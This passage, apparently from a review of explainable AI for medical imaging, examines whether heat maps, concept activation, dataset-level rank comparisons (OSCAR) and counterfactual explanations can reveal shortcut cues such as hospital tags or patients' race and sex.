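The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less, when the network ignored it. For plain gradients, the match with the tag-only map was 0.65 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the one that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the network that ignored the tag had the higher match, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. A person looking at a single gradient map could not have told the two networks apart.

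Guided backpropagation scored highest for the known cue, but this is probably not evidence that it can detect shortcuts. In the earlier tests on photographs, its maps resembled an edge detector's. A tag has sharp edges, so such a map would outline it for any network.

The cue-unknown values are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the reliant network's maps differed from the clean network's even on untagged X-rays. But Arun and colleagues found that maps from two networks trained the same way on the same X-rays often differ about as much, so a difference this large need not come from a shortcut. An auditor also usually has no clean network to compare with. However, the comparison assumes that the reviewer never sees a tagged image, and an auditor with X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data probably would.

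The blur defeated the heat maps even when the researchers knew where to look. On hand X-rays, the match with the correct map was only 0.13 to 0.21. (Another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so this result is less secure than the result for the tag.)

### Testing a named concept

Concept activation tests whether a network's output depends on an idea that a person can name, such as "hospital tag". The usual version is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It works as follows:

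1. Collect images that show the concept and others that do not.
2. Run them through the network, record the features at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Its weights, v, give the direction in which the features move when the concept is present.
3. For each image of the class under study, calculate how fast the class score f rises as the layer's features h move in that direction:

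S = ∇ₕ f(h) · v

4. Report the share of images for which S is positive. Repeat the procedure with different sets of images to see whether the result could be due to chance.

Suppose a layer has two features, and the tag's direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the score's gradient for one X-ray is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because S is positive, a small move in the tag's direction would raise the score, so this X-ray counts towards the total.

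Adebayo and colleagues tested the planted cues alongside six clinical concepts, which were the finger joints and the parts of the wrist and forearm that radiologists examine to judge bone age. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripe and raised no false alarm on the clean network, but it struggled with the blur. When the researchers looked only at the clinical concepts, they could not distinguish the reliant network's results from the clean network's, so the method can find a tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

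They also tried influence functions, which rank training images by how much each one affected the network's error on a test image. When the test image carried the cue, more of the top-ranked training images carried it too. But someone would have to choose such a test image and notice the pattern. A common quality check measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's true class. That share was higher in the networks that relied on the cue, so the check could have increased confidence in a faulty model.

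### Two hundred people judge the models

The same team asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

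| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who saw concept activation results and knew about the cues rejected the model that relied on those cues, giving it a median rating of 2. Every other group's median rating was 3 or higher.

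Among participants who had not been told about the shortcut, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the reliant model from 4 to 3, which indicates hesitation rather than rejection. With influential training images, the clean model also got a 3, so the hesitation had little to do with the shortcut. SmoothGrad produced the same one-point gap between the clean and reliant models as concept activation did among informed participants. The difference between these two methods is therefore smaller than "only one worked" suggests, and medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure.

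### Enlarged hearts and three artefacts

In *Right for the Wrong Reason?* (2023), Sun, Koch and Baumgartner planted cues in chest X-rays and trained models to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The cues imitated real artefacts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the X-ray equipment can cause, and a slanted dark area covering the bottom of the image. The researchers added each cue to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the X-rays with cardiomegaly and to none of the X-rays without it.

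The researchers contaminated the test data in the same proportion. AUC rose with contamination and almost reached 1 when every positive X-ray carried the cue, so choosing between these models by their accuracy on such data would have favored the worst ones.

The team applied five methods to a standard network: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates counterfactual images. The sixth, Attri-Net, is a classifier with a built-in explanation. It first produces a map for each disease, and then a logistic regression calculates the prediction from that map. The map is therefore part of the calculation and not a later approximation of it. (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner also helped to develop Attri-Net.)

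One measure was the share of the cue's pixels that fell within the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions. The other was the similarity between explanations of the same X-ray with and without the cue, which should be low if the cue determines the prediction. The team calculated both only for images where adding or removing the cue changed the prediction, and used at most 100 images each time.

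SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both measures, while the gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, did poorly. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but much worse at finding the vertical lines, probably because one of its patches can cover a small tag but not a long thin line. In the examples the researchers inspected, only Attri-Net showed the lines in a form a person could recognise.

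### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies tested guided backpropagation, the only method they shared, and neither gives much reason to trust it. Sun and colleagues found that it highlighted the cue about as much whether or not the cue had been in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues found it among the methods most prone to false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP, LIME or Attri-Net on their X-rays, so the favourable results from Sun and colleagues do not contradict theirs.

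The studies also measured different things. Sun and colleagues scored only images in which the cue had flipped the prediction, and checked only whether the explanation covered the pixels they had altered. That is a fair test of whether a method can show a known cue, but not of whether a person looking through X-rays and heat maps would discover one they didn't know about.

Their selection of images also weakens the check for false alarms. They expected an ideal method to ignore the cue in networks trained on uncontaminated data, but they scored these networks, too, only on images where the cue had flipped the prediction. The cue had affected those predictions, so a map that highlighted it would have been correct.

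The two studies are compatible if explanations can provide evidence of a visible cue that somebody suspects, but rarely reveal one that nobody suspects. Later experiments support much of this interpretation, but they also show that the evidence for a suspected cue falls short of confirmation.

### Does a highlighted cue confirm reliance?

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. The first version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The second had it on half of each, so it did not help tell them apart, and the third had no watermark. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where it was equally common in both classes.

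The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. For every kind of network, pixels in the watermarked area typically received about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or as irrelevant decoration explained only 2 or 3%.

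A simple edge detector produced similar maps. Storing brightness in reverse, with high numbers for dark pixels, barely changed the pictures or the networks' accuracy. But gradient-based SHAP and one other method now gave the watermark less importance than the same area received without the watermark. Much of the importance these methods assign therefore reflects the image's brightness and sharpness.

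Clark and colleagues studied pets and did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or the patch-based SHAP that did well on chest X-rays. *ViG-Bias* (2024) provides some evidence in Grad-CAM's favour. It used celebrity portraits and a model that had learned to associate blond hair with other features of the face. Grad-CAM maps overlapped significantly more with the face where that association misled the model. This confirmed a suspicion the researchers already had.

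Concept activation can also raise false alarms. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) planted a circular microscope view in photographs of skin lesions. They audited a network trained without this cue, using sets of images in which the cue was increasingly associated with melanoma. Concept activation scores for the cue stayed high. The score from a linear probe, which measures how easily the cue can be read from the network's features, rose as the association strengthened, reaching as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. Both methods were picking up a correlation in the audit images. This matters in medicine because age, sex, income and disease are usually correlated in the data available to auditors.

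Their alternative, ICON, analyses all the listed concepts and the diagnosis together. It divides the variation in a layer's features among them and assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. In networks that had not learned the cue, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to it. In networks that had learned it, the cue's share of the final output rose to 43% as the researchers planted it in more of the melanoma images.

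An auditor who suspects a cue and can edit it can test directly whether the model relies on it, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. Explanations would be most useful before anyone suspects a cue, but they are also weakest at that stage.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the heat maps contain more information than Adebayo's measures suggest. With simple images of shapes, a perfect heat map scored 1.000 on these measures for a known cue, but pure noise scored 0.965. For an unknown cue, the perfect map scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. Because the measures barely separate a perfect explanation from a useless one, they are of little use for comparing the methods in between.

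For each cue, Cardozo's team trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to judge which kind of network had produced a given explanation. On networks left out of its training, the classifier was right for 72 to 83% of heat maps, depending on the cue, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 84 to 90% on images of the marked class that lacked the cue. Heat maps can therefore carry traces of a shortcut even when the shortcut is not in the image, though Cardozo and colleagues describe these traces as often imperceptible to people. The classifier learned from 140 networks already known to be reliant or clean, whereas a hospital has one model and does not know which kind it is.

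Another approach is to look inside the network for signs that it relies on an easily learned cue. Murali, Puli and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics* that a spurious cue becomes a shortcut only if it is easier to learn than the real signs of disease. They measure ease by "prediction depth", the earliest layer at which an image's features lead to the network's final prediction. If a network needs many layers to recognise a collapsed lung but only a few to recognise a chest drain, X-rays with drains will have a low prediction depth.

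*There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) used prediction depth to identify the layers at which a planted shortcut appears, across several shortcuts, datasets and types of network. A shortcut's visual complexity was correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how heavily the network relied on it. A follow-up, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025), found that shortcuts spread over the whole image and shortcuts confined to one spot show up differently across the layers. An unusually early decision could therefore warn of a shortcut even if nobody has identified the cue, though a disease with an obvious sign might produce the same pattern.

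A network can encode a cue in an early layer without relying on it for its prediction. Rane and colleagues found the microscope cue in the early layers of both the clean and the reliant network, because it was in the images. The clean network had discarded it by four layers before the output, while the reliant one carried it through to the prediction. ICON also measures how much of a layer's variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder may mean that the auditor's list is missing a concept.

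Some explanations can reveal cues that reviewers didn't already suspect. *Attri-Net* (2024) repeated the hospital tag experiment and produced one summary image per disease for the whole model. The planted text, "CXR-ROOM1", was clearly legible in the summary for cardiomegaly, so a reviewer could see it without first finding a tagged X-ray. It was also faintly visible in the summary for oedema (excess fluid), which often occurs with cardiomegaly, even though the researchers had tagged only X-rays with cardiomegaly.

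*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found a cue that nobody had planted. Its method ranks many concepts by how much they influence a model that analyses images and text. When the researchers asked such a model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, "wiring" was among the top concepts, and the X-rays that activated it most showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Like the chest drain, these devices show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

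A search like this shortens the list of things to check, but a person still has to recognise that wiring is a shortcut. Reviewing heat maps takes more work. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to go through large sets of them by hand. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking candidate concepts by how their activation changes when the model's mistakes are corrected. A spurious concept tends to become more active when a missed case is corrected and less active when a false alarm is. This method needs no labels for the bias, but it needs mistakes, and the cardiomegaly models made hardly any on test data that contained the same shortcut.

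### How closely a tag resembles sex or age

A hospital tag is an unusually easy shortcut to detect because it is visible, it stays in one place, and no doctor would defend its use. Researchers can also add or remove it without changing the patient, which is how they confirm that a model relies on it. Sex and age have none of these advantages. Achara and colleagues point out that inspecting maps assumes people can see the cue, but networks can recognise sex in brain scans from features that clinicians generally cannot identify.

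Planted cues also tend to be much stronger predictors than the cues in real clinical data. In the bone-age experiment the tag marked a whole class, but in a hospital's records a disease is usually only somewhat more common in one sex or age group. A method that finds the tag could easily miss a weaker cue.

Cues that affect the whole image, such as the background blur, are closer to the demographic case, and explanation methods do worse on them. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs in a training set. The networks relied heavily on lightness, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the association disappeared. Yet the importance that most explanation methods gave to lightness depended on the test image's brightness, and hardly at all on what the network had learned. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes a similar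 colour cast in its benchmark to represent differences between scanners or hospitals.

Researchers can also build the test from real clinical features. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained networks to detect particular features of skin lesions, such as pigmentation or visible blood vessels, and checked whether an audit could identify the feature. Their first attempt failed because one feature, a blue-white veil, was so rare that the "high" and "low" groups used to train its network differed far more in blood vessels than in veils. The network had probably learned the wrong feature, so the researchers did not know which feature the audit should identify.

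The researchers then matched the training images so that the groups differed in one target feature and hardly at all in six others. An audit that used generated images to vary one feature at a time identified the target in all 16 networks trained on these images. Concept activation identified it in 11 and missed it in all four transformers. But the image-based audit also found statistically significant responses in networks trained on shuffled labels, which had no real target. The size of the effect relative to the normal spread of a network's scores distinguished real targets from these false positives, but significance alone did not.

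Sex and age would be harder to isolate than a blue-white veil, because they are correlated with differences in body size, anatomy and disease. An auditor can still test for them if the records include them. Rane and colleagues used ICON with a list of 30 characteristics to explain a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans of middle-aged and older adults. The network was only 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and ICON identified sex as a shortcut. A linear probe on the same network was inconclusive.

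## Can heat maps detect sex or race cues that people cannot see?

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray, and researchers still do not fully know how. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images labelled with patients' self-reported race. On three large US collections of chest X-rays, the networks separated each racial group from the others with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. Each network still achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the two collections it had not been trained on. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96), neck X-rays (0.91), hand X-rays (0.87) and mammograms (0.81).

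In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging. The radiologists' guesses about race were barely better than chance, but they identified sex fairly well. Clinicians generally cannot identify either from a brain scan.

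### Explanations the researchers tested

Gichoya and colleagues first checked whether the networks were relying on ordinary differences between patients. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density and age with 0.61, and diagnoses with at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Bone density differs on average between Black and white patients, so the researchers capped the brightness of the X-rays to hide this difference. Networks trained on the capped images still identified Black patients with an AUC of at least 0.94.

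However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of disease reached only 0.75. Disease patterns may therefore matter more than the other tests suggest, although balancing a dataset usually also makes it smaller, which could have lowered the score.

The networks still predicted race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. This does not rule out an effect from how the images were taken, because exposure and positioning can vary between patients even on a single machine. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that such differences affect the predictions, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes a way to summarise differences between sets of X-rays in words, argues that race prediction depends largely on non-biological factors of this kind.

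### Filtering and cropping the images

The researchers next used a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Slow waves carry broad shapes, such as the outline of the chest, and fast waves carry edges and fine texture. The researchers deleted some of the waves, converted the rest back into an image, and trained a new network on the result.

The networks did well with only coarse detail (low spatial frequencies) until the images were severely blurred. With only fine detail (high spatial frequencies), they did well even when radiologists could not tell that the image was an X-ray. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, also reports results for narrow frequency bands. The AUC for white patients was 0.86 in one of the lowest bands and 0.75 in the highest. Even images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels gave an AUC of at least 0.63.

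Testing different parts of the image did not identify the cue any more clearly. The team divided each X-ray into nine squares, and removing any one of them left an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91. A network trained on a single square from the top row reached 0.87 or 0.88, but one trained on the middle square of the bottom row reached only 0.60. A network tested on the lungs alone reached 0.68 to 0.74, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 on everything except the lungs.

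Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, likewise describe racial cues as spread throughout the X-ray. They found that cropping the image to a box around the lungs can reduce a diagnostic model's use of those cues without making its diagnoses worse, so a developer can weaken a cue without knowing what it is.

Some cues might have no location in the image. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether race can be predicted from the number of pixels at each grey level, ignoring where the pixels are. If a network used these counts, no region of a heat map could represent them.

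### Heat maps of race-detecting networks

Banerjee and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for the race-detecting networks, and five radiologists examined them. They found no anatomical structure that the maps consistently highlighted. The team then covered the highlighted region of each chest X-ray with a rectangle. Race prediction became less accurate, but Gichoya and colleagues report that the AUC was still at least 0.67. The maps had therefore probably marked some useful areas, but much of the information lay elsewhere. (Covering any large area might also reduce accuracy, so a fair test would compare the result with randomly placed rectangles.)

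The choice of heat map method also matters. In *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods*, Konate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on a network that predicted race from chest X-rays. They tested whether the network could predict race from the highlighted area alone, and whether removing that area made the network predict incorrectly. When the area covered 30% of the image, only one method, RISE, passed both tests. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and scores each pixel by how well the network does when that pixel is visible. Even a map that passes both tests highlights almost a third of the X-ray and does not identify the cue within it.

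Heat maps were more useful for heart scans. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, trained a network to tell Black from white participants using MRI scans of 218 people from each group, matched on age and sex. It was 95.9% accurate. The brightest part of the Grad-CAM map was on the heart in only 6% of images. In 42% it was on other anatomy, such as fat under the skin, and in 50% on image artefacts.

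The researchers confirmed this by editing the scans. Cropping them tightly around the heart cut accuracy to 55.4%, close to guessing, while blurring only the heart left it at 91.3%. When they cropped the scans used to train a different kind of model, which outlines the chambers of the heart, the gap in its accuracy between Black and white participants narrowed but did not close. The maps helped because the main cues lay outside the heart, but they did not show what the fat represented. The Black participants had a higher average body mass index, so part of the cue may have been weight.

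### Why a single map misses a faint cue

A cue that is weak everywhere in an image can affect a prediction more than a cue that is strong in one place, yet be almost invisible on a heat map. Suppose a map has 49 cells. Fluid in the lung adds 3 to one cell, and a faint sign of female sex adds 0.1 to every cell. Sex contributes 4.9 of the total 7.9, or 62%. But the cell with the fluid has a value of 3.1 and every other cell has 0.1, about 3% of the maximum, so the doctor sees one bright patch over the fluid.

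Random variation between images makes the problem worse. If it typically changes each cell by 0.3, nobody could notice a difference of 0.1 in one map. Averaging 1,000 maps reduces the random variation to about 0.01, which makes the same difference easy to detect. The auditor still needs a comparison, such as the average map from a model for which sex is less useful in making predictions.

### Comparing maps from a whole dataset

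Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, tried this with brain scans. They first showed that networks could predict sex and race from scans in three datasets. They then trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease, some on ordinary data and others on data where the disease was much more common in one sex or race. The networks trained on sex-skewed data did considerably worse on test data with the opposite skew, as expected if they had learned a shortcut. The drop was smaller for race, partly because the datasets had too few Black participants to create as strong a skew.

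At first, the researchers saw no common pattern in individual Grad-CAM maps, so they ranked brain regions by importance in each scan and averaged the ranks. They then subtracted the ordinary network's ranking from the biased network's to see which regions had become more important. They did the same with a network trained to predict sex or race, and correlated the two sets of differences. For one type of network, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 in two experiments on sex and 0.32 in one on race. For a transformer, they were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.08 in the same experiments.

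Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because both sets of differences subtract the same ranking, so any quirk of the ordinary network appears in both. Even three unrelated rankings with the same spread would give a correlation of about 0.5. Only three of the six results were significant when the researchers used a permutation test to allow for this. One was the 0.08 for race, perhaps because it was lower than chance would produce.

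### How OSCAR works

In December 2025 the same group published an improved method called OSCAR, which removes the ordinary network's ranking by regression instead of subtraction. To test whether a model uses sex as a shortcut, Achara and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take the model under test and train two more. The balanced model predicts the same disease from data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes. The sex model predicts sex from those same images.
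2. Make a heat map for every test image with each of the three models.
3. Divide the images into regions, using a grid, areas that follow the edges in the image, or an anatomical atlas. Calculate the average attribution in each region.
4. Rank the regions within each image, with 1 for the most important. For each model, take each region's median rank over all the images.
5. Use the balanced model's ranking to predict the other two rankings by linear regression, and keep the parts it fails to predict.
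6. Correlate those two remainders.

Write Tᵣ, Sᵣ and Bᵣ for the median rank of region r under the tested, sex and balanced models. The remainders are

tᵣ = Tᵣ − (a + b Bᵣ) and sᵣ = Sᵣ − (c + d Bᵣ)

where the regressions choose a, b, c and d. The partial correlation is

ρ = Σ tᵣ sᵣ / √( Σ tᵣ² × Σ sᵣ² )

with each sum running over the regions. A value near 1 means that the tested model departs from the balanced model in the same places as the sex model does. A value near 0 means that the departures are unrelated.

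In an invented example with four regions, the balanced model ranks the chest wall third, but the tested model and the sex model both rank it first.

| Region | Balanced | Tested | Sex | t | s | t × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower lungs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.04 |
| Upper lungs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| Chest wall | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1.7 | −1.2 | 2.04 |
| Shoulders | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

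The products add up to 3.2, and ρ is 0.87. The ordinary correlation between the tested and sex rankings is only 0.4, because the tested model still uses much the same regions as the balanced one to detect disease. The last column shows that the chest wall accounts for almost two-thirds of the similarity. OSCAR displays these products as colours on the image, producing a single map for the whole dataset.

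### What OSCAR found

The main medical test used chest X-rays of people with and without pleural effusion. Achara and colleagues trained the biased model on 4,975 X-rays of women with effusion and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of women without effusion and 25 of men with it. They trained the balanced model on 2,500 X-rays from each of these four groups. For Alzheimer's disease, the biased training set had 859 scans of healthy women and 459 of men with the disease, but only 21 of healthy men and 8 of women with the disease.

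With the ResNet50 network, the partial correlation on chest X-rays was 0.90 when the researchers used the finer of two grids, and no higher than 0.92 when they divided the image in other ways. On brain scans it was 0.89. With a second network, InceptionV3, it was 0.76 to 0.80 on chest X-rays.

These are extreme conditions. Sex matched the diagnosis in 99.5% of the biased model's training X-rays, so learning to detect effusion was almost the same task as learning to detect sex. The results from less skewed data are more informative. As the researchers raised the number of X-rays in each of the two rare groups from 25 to 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, the partial correlation fell towards zero and accuracy in the worst-served group rose.

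On celebrity portraits, where the task was to detect blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the correlation fell below zero. Achara and colleagues suggest that a negative value indicates a cue concentrated in one area, such as the lower face, that a less biased model avoids. They interpret the fall to zero on chest X-rays as a sign of a more widespread cue, possibly the shadow of breast tissue. This is plausible, but the correlation for InceptionV3 was also slightly negative on chest X-rays.

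They also reduced the weight of the regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut, to check whether those regions mattered. On the portraits, ResNet50's accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30%, and for InceptionV3 it fell from 35% to 33%. OSCAR was therefore much better at detecting the bias in chest X-ray models than at locating a cue that could be suppressed.

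### A readable characteristic is not necessarily a used one

OSCAR compared its correlation with the usual test for encoding. The table shows how well sex could be predicted from the features of the most biased model and the balanced model.

| Images and network | AUC for sex, biased model | AUC for sex, balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
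| Brain scans, ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

For ResNet50 on chest X-rays, the two values are almost the same, although the biased model was far less accurate for its worst-served group. This matches what Brown and colleagues found with age. With InceptionV3, however, the biased model encoded sex more strongly, so encoding can reveal something about bias. But even the balanced InceptionV3 model had an AUC well above 0.5, and an auditor with only one model would not know what value to expect from an unbiased one.

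Other studies found that race could be predicted from models even when learning it would have helped them little or not at all. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction* examined three models that estimate breast density. Race could be predicted from their features with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83, whether or not the training data included racial variation. Models trained without that variation could not have learned race as a shortcut. Lee and colleagues could predict race with about 95% accuracy from each of their models for outlining the heart, whatever the mix of Black and white participants in training.

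Models that have had less chance to learn about race are also not reliably less harmful. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 299 chest X-ray models that used differently trained encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Some encoders had learned from reports that named the patient's race, some from reports without demographic terms, and one had random weights. The median racial gap in false positive rates was between 8.9 and 10.2 percentage points for every kind of encoder, including the random one. The models may still have used race, because Glocker and colleagues found that even random features encode some information about it. But the similar gaps suggest that preventing an encoder from learning about race would not have eliminated the disparity.

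MIT News (2024), however, describes a study in which the models that best predicted demographics also had the largest accuracy gaps between groups, and its researchers suspect demographic shortcuts. This pattern across many models is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether a particular model uses race, since better demographic prediction and larger gaps could have a common cause. Gichoya and colleagues suggested that models appear to use race to produce different outcomes, but acknowledged that their study had not established any new disparity.

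### Limits of comparing rankings

OSCAR requires a label for each patient's sex, or for whichever characteristic the auditor suspects, so it cannot find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. It also requires enough data to train a model on a nearly balanced set of patients. A hospital that has bought a model may not have the developer's training data, and even the researchers could not balance their brain scans completely. If the model trained on balanced data also uses sex, the regression will remove part of the shortcut along with the real signs of disease.

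Each region must cover the same anatomy in every patient. This is roughly true of frontal chest X-rays, and software can align brain scans to an atlas, but photographs of skin lesions would be harder to align. Ranking also discards anything that affects every region equally, so OSCAR can detect a widespread cue only if the cue is stronger in some regions than in others. In the example with 49 cells, the sign of female sex added 0.1 to every cell, so it would not change the ranking.

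The p-values also need caution because they are probably too low. The researchers calculated them by shuffling the regions of each chest X-ray, which had at least 64. A ResNet50 Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells at that image size, so neighbouring regions often repeat the same information.

Finally, two models may rely on the same region but use different cues, since fluid and breast tissue, for example, can appear in the same part of a chest X-ray. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain important for memory, and this area also ranked high for the sex model in the brain-scan experiment. A disease model that relied on this area more than the balanced model did might be using a sex difference in the area's shape or measuring the shrinkage more closely.

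## What do counterfactual explanations reveal about a model's reasons?

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change in the input for the model's prediction to be different. For a chest X-ray, it can sometimes show whether the model relies on fluid or breast tissue, which a heat map cannot. If the altered X-ray shows less fluid, the model probably uses fluid, but if it shows less breast tissue, the model may be using the patient's sex. The idea is easiest to follow with patient records, because each change is to a named variable.

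### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the standard formulation. Write x for the original record, x′ for the altered one, f for the model and y′ for the target prediction. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new prediction is from the target, and the second measures how far the altered record is from the original. The search raises λ step by step until the prediction is close enough to the target.

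The distance d has to compare changes in different units, such as years of age and units of blood pressure. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the median distance between patients' values and the median value. Summing absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short. For one woman in a diabetes dataset, the search found that an insulin level of 154.3 would have given her a risk score of 0.51, close to the target of 0.5.

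A different distance measure can produce a very different explanation. The same researchers trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They searched for the changes that would give five students an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search gave race meaningless values such as 0.3. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed earlier grade averages to impossible values, including −1.6 and 8.4. With the scaled distance above, it kept earlier grades the same and changed the exam score. For the two Black students, it also changed race to white.

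Changing race adds to the distance, so the search would not change it unless that helped to reach the target. The explanations for the two Black students are therefore evidence that the network used race. But for the same network, the explanations for the three white students involved only the exam. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

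Later methods add further requirements. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists the most common:

- Validity: the prediction really changes.
- Proximity: the altered record is close to the original.
- Sparsity: few inputs change.
- Actionability: the changes are possible for the person, so age does not fall and race stays the same.
- Plausibility: the altered record resembles real ones.

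Requiring counterfactuals to be actionable, so that they change only what a patient could change, makes sense when advising the patient but can hide bias from an audit. A search that may not change race or sex cannot show that a model uses them directly. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that explanations built around easy changes might conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and persuade people that the outcome had been under their control.

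### A proxy in a score for extra care

Suppose a hospital offers extra care to patients who score at least 0.60. The score adds 0.10 for each chronic condition and 0.05 for each clinic visit in the past year. A patient with four conditions and three visits scores 0.55 and doesn't get the extra care.

| Record | Conditions | Visits | Score | Extra care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 4 | 3 | 0.55 | No |
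| One more visit | 4 | 4 | 0.60 | Yes |
| One more condition | 5 | 3 | 0.65 | Yes |

The first counterfactual shows that one more visit would have been enough, so an equally ill patient who made four visits gets the care. If people in one group live further from a clinic or cannot take time off work, they will make fewer visits than equally ill people in other groups, and the visit count becomes a proxy for the group. A patient from this group who makes two fewer visits scores 0.10 lower and would need one more chronic condition to get the same score. The counterfactual shows that visits affect the score, but the auditor has to find out separately who has access to clinics.

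The second counterfactual is equally valid, because the patient would also have received the care with one more medical condition. A doctor who read only this explanation would think the model sensible, since sicker patients should get more help, and would not learn that visits affect the score.

The two counterfactuals are equally sparse, because each changes one input. Their scaled distances can differ, but which one is closer depends on the hospital's other patients, even if the model and the patient stay the same. If the median absolute deviation is four for visits and one for conditions, an extra visit has a distance of 0.25 and an extra condition has a distance of 1, so the search returns the visit. If the deviations are one for visits and two for conditions, the distances are 1 and 0.5, and the search returns the condition.

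Both explanations also assume that one input can change while the other stays fixed, but Barocas and colleagues point out that real actions often change several inputs. Because doctors diagnose conditions during visits, an extra visit might also add a recorded condition and raise the score by 0.15. A group with poor access to clinics may therefore have fewer recorded conditions than its members actually have, so even the medically reasonable input could partly be a proxy.

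### Who chooses the explanation

A model's provider may prefer the explanation that mentions only medical conditions. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as reporting a counterfactual that does not rank first by the provider's own criterion, and shows how a provider can hide it by choosing the criterion afterwards.

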